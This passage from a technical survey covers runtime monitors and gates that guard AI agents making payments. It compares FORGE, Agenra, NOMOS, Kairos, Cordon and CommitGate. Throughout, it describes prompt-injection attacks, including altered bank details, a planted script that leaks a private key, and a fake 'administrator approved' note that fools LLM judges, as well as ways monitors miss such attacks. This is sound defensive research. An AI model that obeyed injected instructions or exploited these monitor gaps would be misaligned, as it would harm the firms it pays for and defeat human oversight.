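An injected change of bank details may break no rule about order. What distinguishes it from a legitimate change is its cause. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe FORGE, which records messages, tool calls and tool results as points in a graph. It connects each event to the later events that may depend on it. The rules are in Datalog, a language of if-then rules from database research. Adapted to the firm, their approach looks like this:

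```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
Deny(a) :- ChangeBankDetails(a), Tainted(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

The first rule marks untrusted inputs, such as the invoice, as tainted. The second passes the mark to any event that depends on a tainted one, however long the chain. The third refuses a tainted change of bank details that has no approval. If the agent reads the invoice and then calls the tool that changes the details, the call depends on a message from the model, which depends on the invoice. The call is therefore tainted, and FORGE refuses it.

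The honest €1,200 payment also depends on the invoice, so if the firm applied the third rule to payments, every payment made after the agent read an invoice would need approval. Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies using GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The first refused any consequential call once untrusted content had entered the context. The second checked whether the user had requested the particular effect and where its target came from. Attacks succeeded in less than 1% of runs under either policy, compared with 14.1% without FORGE. The agent completed 33% of legitimate tasks under the first policy, 63% under the second and 84% without FORGE. For payments, these results favour a rule about the source of the account number over a rule about everything the agent has read.

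FORGE guarantees that an action never runs if the rules derive a refusal for it, provided that mediation is complete and the graph records dependencies faithfully. A missing connection in the graph can hide the invoice's influence, and an unnecessary one can cause a needless refusal. The median decision takes less than one millisecond on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench.

The graph can also tie an approval to one agent session, so that it doesn't carry over to the next. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on a drug-safety system whose agents needed a supervisor agent's approval before consulting US drug labels. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs with the requirement only in the prompt, and none in 15 runs with FORGE.

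### Permissions that get used up

Agenra focuses on permissions that run out. Each permission specifies an action, the resources it covers, limits on the arguments and a quota. The monitor keeps one list for the user's permissions and another for the application's ceiling, and both must allow every effect. For each effect, the monitor finds the first matching permission in each list that has quota left and reserves one unit from it. It then checks its other rules, including those about where the data came from. If all the checks pass, it permanently deducts the reserved units and runs the tool.

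The quotas count effects, so they can limit the agent to two payments of at most €1,000 each to one payee. That also caps the total at €2,000, but it rules out the €1,200 invoice. Enforcing the firm's actual cap requires a counter that adds up the euros paid.

When permissions limit the number of payments, widening one can block a legitimate payment and allow an unwanted one. Suppose the first permission allows one payment to Birch and the second allows one to Acme. The agent can pay Acme and then Birch. The firm then widens the first permission to cover either supplier. Paying Acme now uses up the first permission, because it matches, and the agent can't pay Birch because the remaining permission covers only Acme. It can instead pay Acme a second time.

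Choosing more cleverly which permission to use up cannot always prevent such losses. Suppose one permission covers a single payment to Acme or Birch, and another covers a single payment to Acme or Cole. If the agent pays Acme first, the monitor has to use up one permission without knowing whether the agent will pay Birch or Cole next, and the next payment may need the one it used.

Agenra therefore checks revisions before the firm installs them. If $P$ and $A$ are the user's and the application's lists, and $P'$ and $A'$ are the revised ones, it looks for a proof that

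$$\mathrm{Adm}(P, A) \subseteq \mathrm{Adm}(P', A')$$

where $\mathrm{Adm}$ is the set of call sequences that the monitor admits. In words, everything that worked before must still work. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 test revisions, and Agenra certified all 21 that preserved the existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. The certificate does not establish that a revision is safe. Raising a quota from one payment to two preserves every old workflow and also permits a second payment.

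Agenra has stronger assurance than the other systems here. The team proved its theorems in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and the monitor runs compiled Lean code that the proofs cover. The proofs do not cover the Python layer that translates policies and passes calls to the core, or the declarations of each tool's effects.

### From a written policy to a gate

Most firms already have their rules in a policy document, and NOMOS starts from one. Its compiler parses the document, uses a language model to extract candidate rules, checks them with fixed code and turns the rules that pass into a gate. The gate evaluates each call without running a model, and a decision takes microseconds. It also stores facts from tool results and user messages.

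The extracted rules contained some serious mistakes. The clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it, so no conversation could start. Another rule required the user's confirmation for eight tools that only read data. Others referred to arguments or tools that did not exist. A fixed set of checks against the tool definitions repaired or rejected 37% of the 79 candidate rules for the airline domain of τ²-bench and 13% of the 53 for retail. A more capable extraction model made some of the same kinds of mistakes.

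NOMOS has no formal proof that its rules match the policy. In tests on τ²-bench, the share of state-changing calls that violated the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for airlines and from 30.8% to 6.9% for retail. The airline baseline drops to 36.8% under a more lenient reading of the clause about user confirmation.

In the AgentDojo banking tests, which are closer to the firm's situation, the attack success rate fell from 46.5% to zero over 288 combinations of task and attack. Most of this drop comes from one rule, which allows payments only to recipients that the user named or that appear in the transaction history. For seven of the nine attack goals, the result depends on whether the user named the target.

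Yu and colleagues compared the NOMOS rule with Progent, a system in which a language model writes a policy for each task from the user's request. Under Progent, 5.6% of attacks succeeded, all in tasks where the request did not name the recipient's account. A request such as "pay the bill, like last month" contains no account number for the model to put in the policy. The NOMOS rule blocked payments to the attacker's account however the user phrased the request. It also blocked payment of a legitimate bill whose account number appeared only in the bill itself, because such a payment looks the same as an attack.

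### Missing and mistranslated rules

A monitor proven to enforce its rule correctly will still enforce a wrong rule. The NOMOS banking rule, for example, has an authorisation gap. In 8 of the 288 combinations, the agent sent the injected payment to someone in the transaction history, and the gate allowed it because the rule permitted it. The attacker's own account received nothing, but the user had not asked for the payment.

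Agenra's main example, in which a person had to think of each rule, shows how hard it is to notice a missing one. The agent must remove the private fields from a report and send the result to Alice once. The original policy required only that the message be public and go to Alice's address, so the agent could still send her any other public text. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues added a rule that the message must come from the step that removes private fields. An attacker's text could still go through that step and use up the only permitted release. A further rule about the step's input prevented this and still allowed all six legitimate orders of the workflow.

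The default verdict affects whether anyone notices a gap in the rules. If the monitor refuses calls that no rule covers, a missing permission blocks someone's work, and they complain. If it allows them, as AgentSpec does, a missing restriction goes unnoticed until someone exploits it. Refusing by default is therefore better for payments, but it would not have helped in Agenra's example, where a permission existed and was too broad.

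A rule can also exist but differ slightly from the policy. The retail policy in τ-bench requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Agent-C's version accepts a payment method if it matches the one on the order or if its identifier contains the text "gift_card". Kamath and colleagues consider this a faithful translation, but the condition would also accept a gift card that belongs to somebody else or doesn't exist. The refund tool or another rule would have to reject it.

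There is little evidence on how common such errors are. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. That benchmark did not involve payment policies, and Dantas and colleagues give most of their main findings the lowest certainty rating. The figure suggests that such errors may be a serious risk, but it is not a reliable estimate of how often they occur in payment rules.

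Results for monitoring rules vary. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C specifications from the retail policy. The agent's compliance and task success were exactly the same as with the handwritten version, but this was one test with one small model as the agent. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules, which caught 87% of risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. They also report 95.56% for household robots, but this figure is hard to interpret because they call it precision in one place and the share of risky cases stopped in another.

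Some of o1's rules were too narrow, such as one that protected only the system files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as a ban on pouring liquids that also stopped the robot from watering plants. A refund rule could fail in the same two ways, by covering only the fraud cases in its examples or by banning all refunds.

The checks in NOMOS catch some of these errors. Yu and colleagues compare the rules with tool definitions, then replay the rules over recorded runs of an agent without a gate and count how often each rule would have refused a call in a successful task. In the domain they used for development, this revealed a rule that would have refused 95.9% of such calls. On the two test domains, no rule reached the 90% level that triggers a warning, although one reached 83.3% on a tool with only six calls. Replay can find rules that are too strict but not rules that are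 missing, because it only counts refusals.

Palumbo and colleagues address omissions more directly by checking whether each requirement in the written policy has at least one formal rule, and whether each rule has support in the text. Yu and colleagues point out that the FORGE paper does not report how often its analyses of the finished rules find defects, so it is hard to judge how much such checking helps. Checking also cannot supply a requirement that the written policy leaves out.

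To check its rules, the firm needs example payments with the verdict it expects for each, preferably from someone who did not write the rules. The examples should include the €1,200 invoice split into two payments of €600, because only someone who knows why the approval threshold exists would recognise that the rules should catch it.

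## What a gate can enforce, and what holding an effect adds

A gate is a monitor that allows or blocks each proposed action before the action commits, and it cannot wait for more evidence. A gate cannot enforce some rules, however carefully the firm writes them. A monitor that can hold a payment for a while can enforce more rules than a gate, and it has more evidence in doubtful cases.

### Soundness and transparency

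*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) sets two requirements for any mechanism that enforces a rule on a running program. The mechanism must be sound, so that everything it lets out obeys the rule, and transparent, so that every run that already obeys the rule keeps its meaning. The firm needs both, because a gate could be sound by blocking every payment or transparent by allowing every payment.

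*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) adapts these requirements to agents whose actions are irreversible. Ray's gate bases each decision on the effects committed so far, the proposed action, and the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the payee is on the approved list. The main theorem assumes these answers are always right. To count as transparent, the gate must pass every action of a compliant run immediately and unchanged.

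The gate may also replace one action with another, for example by submitting a request for approval in place of a €2,500 transfer. Ray proves that this option does not let a gate enforce any additional rules, although it can make a refusal less disruptive.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

The theorem concerns safety policies. A safety policy is a rule that, if broken, is broken at a definite point in the run, and nothing that happens later can repair the breach. The daily cap is a safety policy because once €2,100 has gone to one payee, no later payment can bring the day's total back under €2,000.

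For a policy $P$, let $\mathrm{Good}(P)$ be the set of finite histories that do not yet contain an irreparable breach. Ray shows that a gate can enforce $P$ soundly and transparently if and only if $P$ is a safety policy and a program can decide whether a history belongs to $\mathrm{Good}(P)$. The only exception is a policy that forbids every run. The paper also gives a version of this result for gates with limited memory, which must be able to recognise the histories in $\mathrm{Good}(P)$ using only that memory.

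One half of the proof constructs a gate. When the agent proposes action $a$ after history $u$, the gate allows $a$ if $ua \in \mathrm{Good}(P)$ and blocks it otherwise. The committed history therefore never leaves $\mathrm{Good}(P)$, so the gate is sound. The gate is also transparent, because a compliant run contains only good histories and the gate never blocks any of its actions.

For the other half, suppose a sound and transparent gate enforces a policy that is not a safety policy. Then some infinite run $x = x_1x_2x_3\dots$ violates the policy, although every finite beginning of $x$ is also the beginning of a compliant run. Suppose the gate receives $x$ one action at a time. When each $x_t$ arrives, the gate has the same information as it would in one of those compliant runs, so transparency requires it to allow $x_t$. The gate therefore commits all of $x$, which contradicts soundness,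 so the policy must be a safety policy. The gate also serves as the program that recognises good histories, because a history is good exactly when the gate would allow every action in it.

The published proof has a gap at the step where it derives a contradiction. Ray's formal definition of soundness forbids only histories that no continuation could make obey the policy, and $x$ contains none. The argument works if soundness requires the whole run to obey the policy. Ligatti and colleagues define soundness this way, and Ray's own example assumes the same definition.

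That example is the rule that every payment to a supplier must eventually be followed by a confirmation message. Suppose the agent proposes the €1,200 payment. If the gate allows it and the agent never sends the message, the run breaks the rule and the money has already left. If the gate blocks it, the gate may have interfered with an agent that was about to send the message. No finite history can show that the rule has been broken, because the confirmation could always come later.

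The firm can get most of what it wants from a different rule, which forbids a second payment until the first is confirmed. This is a safety policy, and it leaves at most one payment unconfirmed. A one-hour deadline would not work as well, because a gate can block actions but cannot stop the hour from passing.

### What edit automata add

An edit automaton is a monitor that can suppress an action and insert actions of its own. To enforce the confirmation rule, it suppresses and stores the payment until the agent sends the confirmation, then releases the payment followed by the confirmation. It never releases the payment if the agent doesn't send the confirmation. A compliant run produces the same effects in the same order, but with a delay.

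*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) generalises this method. It shows that monitors that can only halt a program can enforce only safety policies, while edit automata can enforce any reasonable "infinite renewal" property. An infinite run satisfies such a property exactly when it keeps returning to points where the history so far is valid. The automaton stores actions while the history is invalid and releases them at the next valid point. Infinite renewal properties include every safety policy and some non-safety policies, such as the confirmation rule.

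An edit automaton can enforce more than a gate only if the program can continue without the stored action's result. In their 2003 paper, Ligatti and colleagues define a stricter form of enforcement, in which the monitor must output each valid action before it processes the next. They recommend it for interactive programs that need an action to return a value. For example, if a confirmation has to quote the bank's transaction number, the agent cannot write the confirmation while the payment is in storage, so the edit automaton has no advantage over a gate.

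Neither a gate nor holding an effect can enforce certain other rules, because a monitor observes only one run. Suppose the firm wants the agent to pay the same amount whether an invoice comes from a large supplier or a small one. A single payment cannot violate this rule, because the rule compares what the agent did with what it would have done in a different run. The firm could instead test for such bias before deployment.

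### Counters and the analysis of rules

For most payment rules, it is easy to check whether a history follows them, but analysing the rules in advance can be much harder. For example, the firm might want a tool that checks whether a set of rules can ever block anything, since rules that never block are probably a mistake. According to Ray, whether such a tool can exist depends on how the rules use counters.

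If the rule language has two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero, it can simulate any computer program. Ray constructs a policy that reaches a forbidden state exactly when the simulated program halts. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts, so no tool can determine for every policy in this language whether it ever blocks anything.

The problem becomes solvable if counters only go up and each test compares one counter, plus the proposed amount if necessary, with a fixed number. Counters for individual payees must also be independent of each other. Two simplifications then make the analysis finite:

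- **One value above the cap.** A total above €2,000 can never come back down, so the tool can treat all such totals as the same. In whole euros, this leaves 2,002 values to consider.
- **One payee.** If any payee's total can exceed the cap in some run, it can also do so in a run with no other payees. The tool therefore needs to examine only one.

The search uses memory polynomial in the size of the rules (the complexity class PSPACE), although it may be slow. The firm's daily cap meets these restrictions if a trusted clock dates each payment, because each day then has a new counter. A rule that total refunds must not exceed total payments does not meet them, because it compares two counters, and such comparisons can simulate counters that go down.

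A gate can still enforce the refund rule by comparing the two totals before each refund. The firm loses only the assurance that a tool can analyse every rule set of this kind. A tool may still be able to analyse the firm's own rules, which are probably far simpler than the ones in the proof.

### When the answers come from a judge

The theorem no longer guarantees anything if the answers can be wrong. For example, a judge may have to decide whether an invoice is genuine. The judge can miss a violation or block a legitimate payment, and reducing one kind of error generally increases the other.

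Suppose the judge gives each payment a risk score and the gate blocks payments above some threshold. A lower threshold catches more violations but also blocks more legitimate payments. Let $I$ be the information available before the payment commits. For a miss rate of at most $\beta$, Ray writes the lowest achievable false-block rate as

$$\mathrm{roc}_I(\beta) = \min_{\varphi}\{\Pr(\text{block} \mid \text{legitimate}) : \Pr(\text{allow} \mid \text{violation}) \le \beta\},$$

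where $\varphi$ ranges over all decision rules that use $I$, including randomised ones. By a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rule compares how likely the information is for a violation with how likely it is for a legitimate payment. Combining several judges cannot beat this limit if they all use the same information. More information can lower the limit, but a particular judge may fail to use it.

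Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, one call followed an instruction from the user, and the other followed an instruction from a tool's output, which made it unauthorised. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call a higher risk score in 116 pairs. A judge with 3 billion did so in only 15 and scored the other 108 as ties.

Small miss rates add up when an attacker can try repeatedly. If the judge misses each violation independently with probability $\beta$, at least one of $H$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-\beta)^H$. With a 5% miss rate and 20 attempts, this is 64%. Real attempts are not independent, but the firm should not treat a 5% miss rate per payment as a 5% risk per task.

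Ray also describes a way to set the threshold with a statistical guarantee. The firm collects $n$ known violations, ranks them by risk score and, for a target miss rate $\tau$, sets the threshold at the $\lfloor (n+1)\tau \rfloor$-th lowest score. If that rank is zero, the gate must block everything, so a 5% target requires at least 19 violations. To keep the risk at 5% over a 20-step task, the basic method sets a target of 0.25% per step, which requires at least 399 violations. Few firms will have that many examples of fraud against their own agent.

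In Ray's main test, 23 judges scored 97 legitimate requests and 35 attack goals from AgentDojo. With a 5% target for missed attacks, every judge had to block everything because only half of the 35 attacks were available for calibration, which was too few. With a 10% target, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of legitimate requests. The requests and attack goals were given without their surrounding context, which may explain much of the poor performance. With the same 10% target on a separate set of 60 hand-written tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter judge blocked only 3% of legitimate calls.

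The guarantee also holds only if future violations resemble the examples, and an attacker can design violations that don't. Ray added a short text to each attack saying that an administrator had approved the action in advance. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. Two agents that behave identically without a gate might respond differently to a refusal, with one giving up and the other trying a different account. Ray proves that recordings of ungated runs therefore cannot determine how well a gate will perform.

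In live tests over 949 runs, a gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge reduced successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison of 389 cases with and without this gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 only with it. For a gate with a 7-billion-parameter judge, the figures were 29 and 22. Some of these differences in outcome may be ordinary variation between runs, but the gate with the larger judge did not clearly help.

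### Three ways to hold an effect

Holding an effect lets the judge use evidence that appears later. Kairos, the monitor of Hempel and colleagues, delays the decision on an effect from when the agent proposes it until just before it would become irreversible. In their main example, an agent setting up a software project reads a guide written by an attacker and installs a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many projects have such scripts, so the installation alone is weak evidence of an attack. Kairos holds it and lets the agent continue. When the script runs, it tries to send a private key to the attacker. The policy blocks this request, and the attempt gives the judge good reason to discard the script.

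Kairos makes one of three decisions about each effect. It releases the effect, refuses it permanently or defers it. How it can defer an effect depends on what the effect changes and whether the agent needs an answer:

| Type of effect | What happens during the delay | Example at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Staged | Kairos applies the change to a copy that only the agent uses | An edit to a payee list stored as a local file |
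| Stalled | Kairos keeps the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply | A bank transfer that needs only an acknowledgement |
| Blocking | The agent waits for a decision before the request goes out | A query for the current balance |

A bank transfer cannot be staged, because the bank keeps the account and the firm has no copy of it to test the transfer on. The prototype stalls web requests that change state, so it would normally stall a transfer. But if the agent's next step needs the bank's transaction number, a stand-in reply is useless, and the firm should treat the transfer as blocking. The prototype would not detect this case by itself, because it sorts requests by their HTTP method.

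A stand-in reply can also mislead the agent, which might mark the invoice as paid and email the supplier. Kairos therefore groups these later effects with the deferred one and decides them together. The edit to the invoice record stays on the copy, and Kairos holds any email based on the stand-in reply until the judge has ruled. If the judge refuses the payment, Kairos discards the group and notifies the agent. It cannot erase the stand-in reply from the agent's context, so an agent that ignores the notice may still act on that reply.

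The prototype can keep only one group open at a time, and a second request that changes state forces it to settle the first group. If the agent splits the €1,200 invoice into two payments of €600, the judge may have to rule on the first before it can consider them together.

### How Kairos decides

Hempel and colleagues divide their claim of confinement into three guarantees, which do not depend on how the judge rules:

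- Every effect that leaves the isolated environment passes the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes observable outside.

Kairos first checks each effect against the firm's policy and refuses any effect that an explicit rule forbids. Otherwise, it checks whether the values that control the effect, such as the recipient's account number, come from a trusted source, and whether the destination may receive the data. If both checks pass, Kairos releases the effect; otherwise, it sends the effect to a judge, which can be a language model or a person.

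Kairos would therefore release a payment to an account number that the clerk gave in the request, and defer a payment to a number that appears only in the invoice. It checks whether a value is trusted by comparing text, ignoring spaces and capitalisation. "1200" and "1,200.00" would not match, so a rule about amounts could cause needless deferrals. An attacker who uses a trusted account number would pass the check on the recipient.

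The judge can release only effects that the policy defers, so it cannot override a refusal. The firm should therefore put its fixed limits, such as the daily cap, into rules that refuse effects rather than defer them. If the judge fails or gives an unreadable answer, Kairos refuses the effect.

### Tests of Kairos

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as both agent and judge, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7% over 629 attack cases. No attack succeeded in the banking tasks. Benign utility was 85.1% with Kairos and 82.7% for the undefended agent. This difference is about two of the 97 tasks, and each configuration was run once, so it is not evidence that Kairos improves the agent.

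A strict version that refused everything the policy could not approve had about the same attack success rate, but its benign utility was only 42.7%. So the policy accounts for most of the security in this test, and deferral and the judge recover the utility that the strict version loses. In runs without an attack, the policy released 83% of effects, and the judge wrongly refused only one of the rest.

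Hempel and colleagues also ran CaMeL, the defence that fixes its plan in advance. It allowed only 0.2% of attacks but completed 38.0% of benign tasks, about half the share that *ConfGuard* reports. The two tests may have used different models and settings, so it is safer to compare defences within one paper than across papers.

An adaptive attacker did better against Kairos. In AutoDojo, an extension of AgentDojo, a language model rewrites each injection over six rounds to get past the defence. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 8.8% of these attacks succeeded, compared with a published rate of 52.4% without a defence. This attacker learns only whether each attempt succeeded, so someone who knew the policy and could practise against the same judge might do considerably better.

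The attacks that still succeeded were on tasks in which the user told the agent to follow a document, and the judge mistook the attacker's instructions in that document for the user's. This is a serious weakness for a firm whose clerk tells the agent to "pay this invoice as instructed", so the judge should not have the final say over a change of bank details.

Deferral also works less well on longer tasks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, Kairos kept benign utility close to the undefended level (51.7% against 53.3%), but under attack its utility was 37.1%, against 55.5% undefended. Tasks that continued past one held effect retained 90% of their utility, while those that continued past two or more retained 62%. Later steps often needed something the held effects had not yet produced.

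The isolation layer adds about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per network request. Calls to the judge increased token use by 17.7% in benign runs and 33.6% under attack. If the judge is a person, waiting for a decision will take far longer than the delays from the isolation layer.

Hempel and colleagues built Kairos for coding agents, and no test involved a real bank. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so the team connected Kairos to them through an adapter instead of the virtual machine that provides isolation. The attacks therefore tested the policy, the deferral and the judge, but not the claim that every effect passes through the monitor.

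### Holding a whole task

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, hold the effects of a task and judge them as a unit. Their system, Cordon, works in three phases:

1. **Prepare.** Cordon makes local changes on a copy and places outgoing requests in an outbox without sending them. It also records which earlier results influenced each change or request.
2. **Validate.** It checks all pending changes and requests together against the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy.
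3. **Commit or abort.** If the check succeeds, Cordon makes the local changes permanent and sends the approved requests. Otherwise, it discards the changes and cancels the requests.

Chen and colleagues state the condition for a commit as

$$\mathrm{commit}(T) \Rightarrow \mathrm{valid}(T,C_t) \wedge \mathrm{staged}(E) \wedge \mathrm{recoverable}(W,D).$$

Here $T$ is the task's transaction and $C_t$ is the combination of intent, authority and policy at time $t$. $E$ is the set of outgoing effects, and $W$ and $D$ are the local writes and deletions. Before anything commits, the transaction must be valid, the outgoing effects must still be pending, and Cordon must be able to reverse the local changes.

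Holding payments handles the split invoice better than a gate does. Both €600 payments wait in the outbox, so a rule can add them up and require approval for the €1,200 total before either goes out. A gate with a running total would already have released the first €600 by the time the second payment arrived. The firm still has to write the rule, and the agent could avoid it by paying the two halves in separate tasks, unless the rule also counts earlier payments.

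Holding outgoing requests does not make them succeed or fail together. Cordon can apply its local changes as a unit, but the bank might accept a payment and the mail server might then reject the confirmation. An edit automaton enforces the confirmation rule only if every action it releases takes effect. After a rejection, the firm would need to keep trying to deliver the confirmation and might never succeed.

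Like other monitors inside the agent framework, Cordon cannot hold anything that bypasses it. It blocks tools whose effects it cannot determine, or records their use as a breach of the boundary.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows, each of which had several tool calls and ended in a violation if nothing intervened. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit. Adapters that imitated existing types of defence stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 only after the damage. The team designed the workflows around violations that appear only across several steps, and compared Cordon with adapters it had built instead of the original defences. The result shows that checking a whole task can catch such violations, but does not reliably estimate how often Cordon would catch them elsewhere. The violations involved sensitive files, leaked secrets and mass deletions, but no payments.

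The average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds with it, including the wait for approvals, when the test approved every request. When the test rejected risky requests, the average with Cordon fell to 23.6 seconds because rejection ended some runs early. Token use was 24% to 28% lower with Cordon. Every workflow in the test contained a violation, so a firm with mostly honest invoices should not expect the same reduction.

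Cordon had little effect on task success on subsets of two ordinary benchmarks. On τ-bench, the success rate was 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On Terminal-Bench, it was 100% in both cases.

Cordon can also undo local mistakes. In 15 trials with deliberately failed steps, the task could continue correctly after every rollback, and the median rollback took about 4 milliseconds. Restoring the files with Git, a version-control tool, and deleting any new ones worked in 12 of the 15. These tests covered only files, which Cordon can restore because it keeps their earlier state.

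### Compensation after the fact

After the bank has made a transfer, the firm can only try to compensate for it with another effect, such as a refund. Chen and colleagues connect this approach to sagas, a database technique from the 1980s in which a long process pairs its steps with others that counteract them. If an effect has already left, Cordon does not recover the money, but it records where the effect went, what influenced it and who authorised it, so that someone can decide how to compensate.

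A refund is a weaker safeguard than holding the payment because it depends on whoever has the money. A regular supplier will probably return an accidental overpayment or deduct it from the next invoice, but a thief will not, and may empty the account before anyone notices. Even a successful refund takes time, and until it arrives the firm may be unable to make other payments from its €10,000 balance.

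A refund also does not repair a breach of the daily cap, since €2,100 still went out that day. The firm could instead require that every mistaken payment eventually be refunded. A gate cannot enforce that rule, because it has the same form as the confirmation rule, and an edit automaton cannot enforce it either if it cannot make the recipient return the money.

Compensation works better for changes the firm controls. If the agent overwrites a supplier's bank details, the firm can restore the old ones, but this does not recover payments already sent to the new account. Compensating actions need checks too, because an attacker could persuade the agent that a legitimate payment was a mistake and have it request a refund.

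Holding every small payment to known suppliers may cost a firm more than occasionally seeking a refund. If the payee is new or the bank details have changed, the firm should hold the payment or use a method with a built-in delay, such as a card payment that reserves the money first and collects it later.

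## Matching the approval to the exact effect at commit

A payment commits anywhere from seconds to days after its approval. In the meantime, the approver may withdraw the approval, or somebody may change the supplier's bank details. The approval may also never have covered the payment, for example if the approver's screen showed one account number and the request contained another. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proposes a rule for all of these cases called commit-time authorisation. It requires the exact effect to have one complete justification that is valid at the moment of commit.

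### What must hold at commit

A justification is a bundle of signed claims about one approval. Each claim comes from the service that keeps the relevant record. For the firm's €1,200 payment, the claims can cover five conditions:

- The approval is live, so it has not expired and nobody has revoked it.
- The premises are current. These are facts the approver relied on, such as the version of the supplier's bank details on file.
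- The dependencies are finished, such as a confirmation from the warehouse that the goods arrived.
- The approval matches the exact request, including the payee, the amount and the account number.
- The path is permitted, meaning that the task that produced the payment is still allowed to finish. This fails if the clerk has cancelled the task.

Let $\sigma$ be the state of all the records at commit, $c$ the exact effect, $\Pi$ the policy and $J$ a justification. In simplified notation, the validity condition is

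$$\mathrm{Valid}_\Pi((\sigma,c),J) \iff \mathrm{Live}(\sigma,J) \wedge \mathrm{Current}(\sigma,J) \wedge \mathrm{Done}(\sigma,J) \wedge \mathrm{Match}(c,J) \wedge \mathrm{Permitted}(\sigma,J).$$

If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of justifications available for the payment, commit-time authorisation holds when at least one of them is valid:

$$\exists J \in \mathcal{C} : \mathrm{Valid}_\Pi((\sigma,c),J).$$

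The bundle must also contain every claim that the policy requires, each signed by the right service, and all the claims must belong to the same approval. Every policy must require a live approval and an exact match. The firm decides which of the other conditions apply to each kind of effect.

### Mixing evidence from two approvals

A payment can go wrong if the claims are not all required to belong to one approval. Suppose a manager approves the €1,200 payment to Acme (approval 3) while version 7 of Acme's bank details is on file. Somebody then changes the details, which become version 8. The manager approves the payment again (approval 4), has doubts about the new account and revokes approval 4, but forgets about approval 3.

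No live approval now covers the payment. Approval 3 is live, but the manager gave it for an account that is no longer on file. A monitor that checks each fact separately would accept the payment anyway:

| Evidence | Is the approval live? | Does it cover version 8? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, only version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes |
| Each fact checked separately | Yes, from approval 3 | Yes, from approval 4 |

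The €1,200 goes to the account that made the manager suspicious. The logical mistake is that

$$(\exists J : \mathrm{Live}(\sigma,J)) \wedge (\exists J : \mathrm{Current}(\sigma,J))$$

does not imply

$$\exists J : (\mathrm{Live}(\sigma,J) \wedge \mathrm{Current}(\sigma,J)).$$

This failure is called pooling. Santos-Grueiro proves that checking the claims one by one is unsound even if every service issues them honestly. CommitGate, the monitor in the paper, prevents pooling by requiring every claim in a bundle to carry the same identifier. The approval service must never reuse an identifier, because if approvals 3 and 4 shared one, the mixed bundle could pass.

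If the manager had left approval 4 in place, CommitGate would still reject the mixed bundle, but it would accept approval 4's own bundle and the payment would go ahead.

Pooling has so far appeared only in constructed tests. In one, based on LangChain's approval feature, CommitGate rejected a bundle that combined claims from two approvals. When the identifier check was removed, the write went through. The firm should rule out pooling when it designs its monitor, but there is no evidence yet that it has caused losses.

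### How CommitGate decides

CommitGate receives the exact effect and an ordered list of candidate justifications. The agent may pass along the candidates' identifiers, but trusted code fetches the claims from the services that own them. CommitGate then takes each candidate in turn:

1. It checks that the candidate contains every claim the policy requires. If one is missing, it makes a note and moves on to the next candidate.
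2. It verifies the signatures, looks up the current state and tests the validity condition.
3. If the candidate is valid, it sends the effect to the provider, which checks the authority again in the same indivisible step as the write.

If no candidate passes, CommitGate refuses the effect. It reports missing evidence if the list was empty or any candidate was incomplete. Otherwise it reports a guarded abort, which means the evidence was present but stale or didn't match. The firm can use the reported reason to decide whether to repair its software or ask the manager for a new approval. In the example, CommitGate reports a guarded abort because approval 3 relies on version 7, which is out of date, and the manager revoked approval 4.

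The provider has to repeat the check because the manager could revoke an approval just after CommitGate's check. The provider can close this gap with a database lock or with a conditional write, which fails if the records have changed. The provider should also search the whole list of approvals again. If it rechecks only the selected approval and the manager has revoked that one, it will refuse a payment that another valid approval covers.

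Santos-Grueiro compared four defences on three small services, which controlled a web page, support tickets and code branches. Each service had four authorised cases and four unauthorised ones. Every defence allowed all 12 authorised effects. With no check, all 12 unauthorised effects went through. A second check of the final record just before the write stopped only three. A full check inside the provider stopped all 12, with or without CommitGate in front of it.

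A bank that performed every check itself would not need CommitGate for safety, though CommitGate could refuse bad requests earlier and give clearer reasons. CommitGate is necessary if the provider leaves some checks to it. In one of the paper's setups, Git checks that the approval and the old value are current, and CommitGate performs the other checks.

### When approvals and accounts belong to different services

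A lock works only if one service controls all the records. Suppose the bank keeps the account and the payee list, while the firm's system keeps the approvals. The bank can check the payee's details as it pays, but it cannot stop a manager from revoking an approval in the firm's system at the same moment.

CommitGate handles this case with a single-use reservation. After CommitGate selects a valid justification, the approval service checks it and issues the reservation, which lists the approval, the policy version, the exact effect, the version of the payee's details, an expiry time and an identifier that works only once. The bank verifies the reservation and uses it up in the same step as the payment. This prevents a second payment from the same reservation, but if the bank's reply is lost, the agent still doesn't know what happened.

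The reservation can outlive the approval. If it lasts for a time $\tau$ and each service's clock is within $\epsilon$ of the true time, the bank can use it at most

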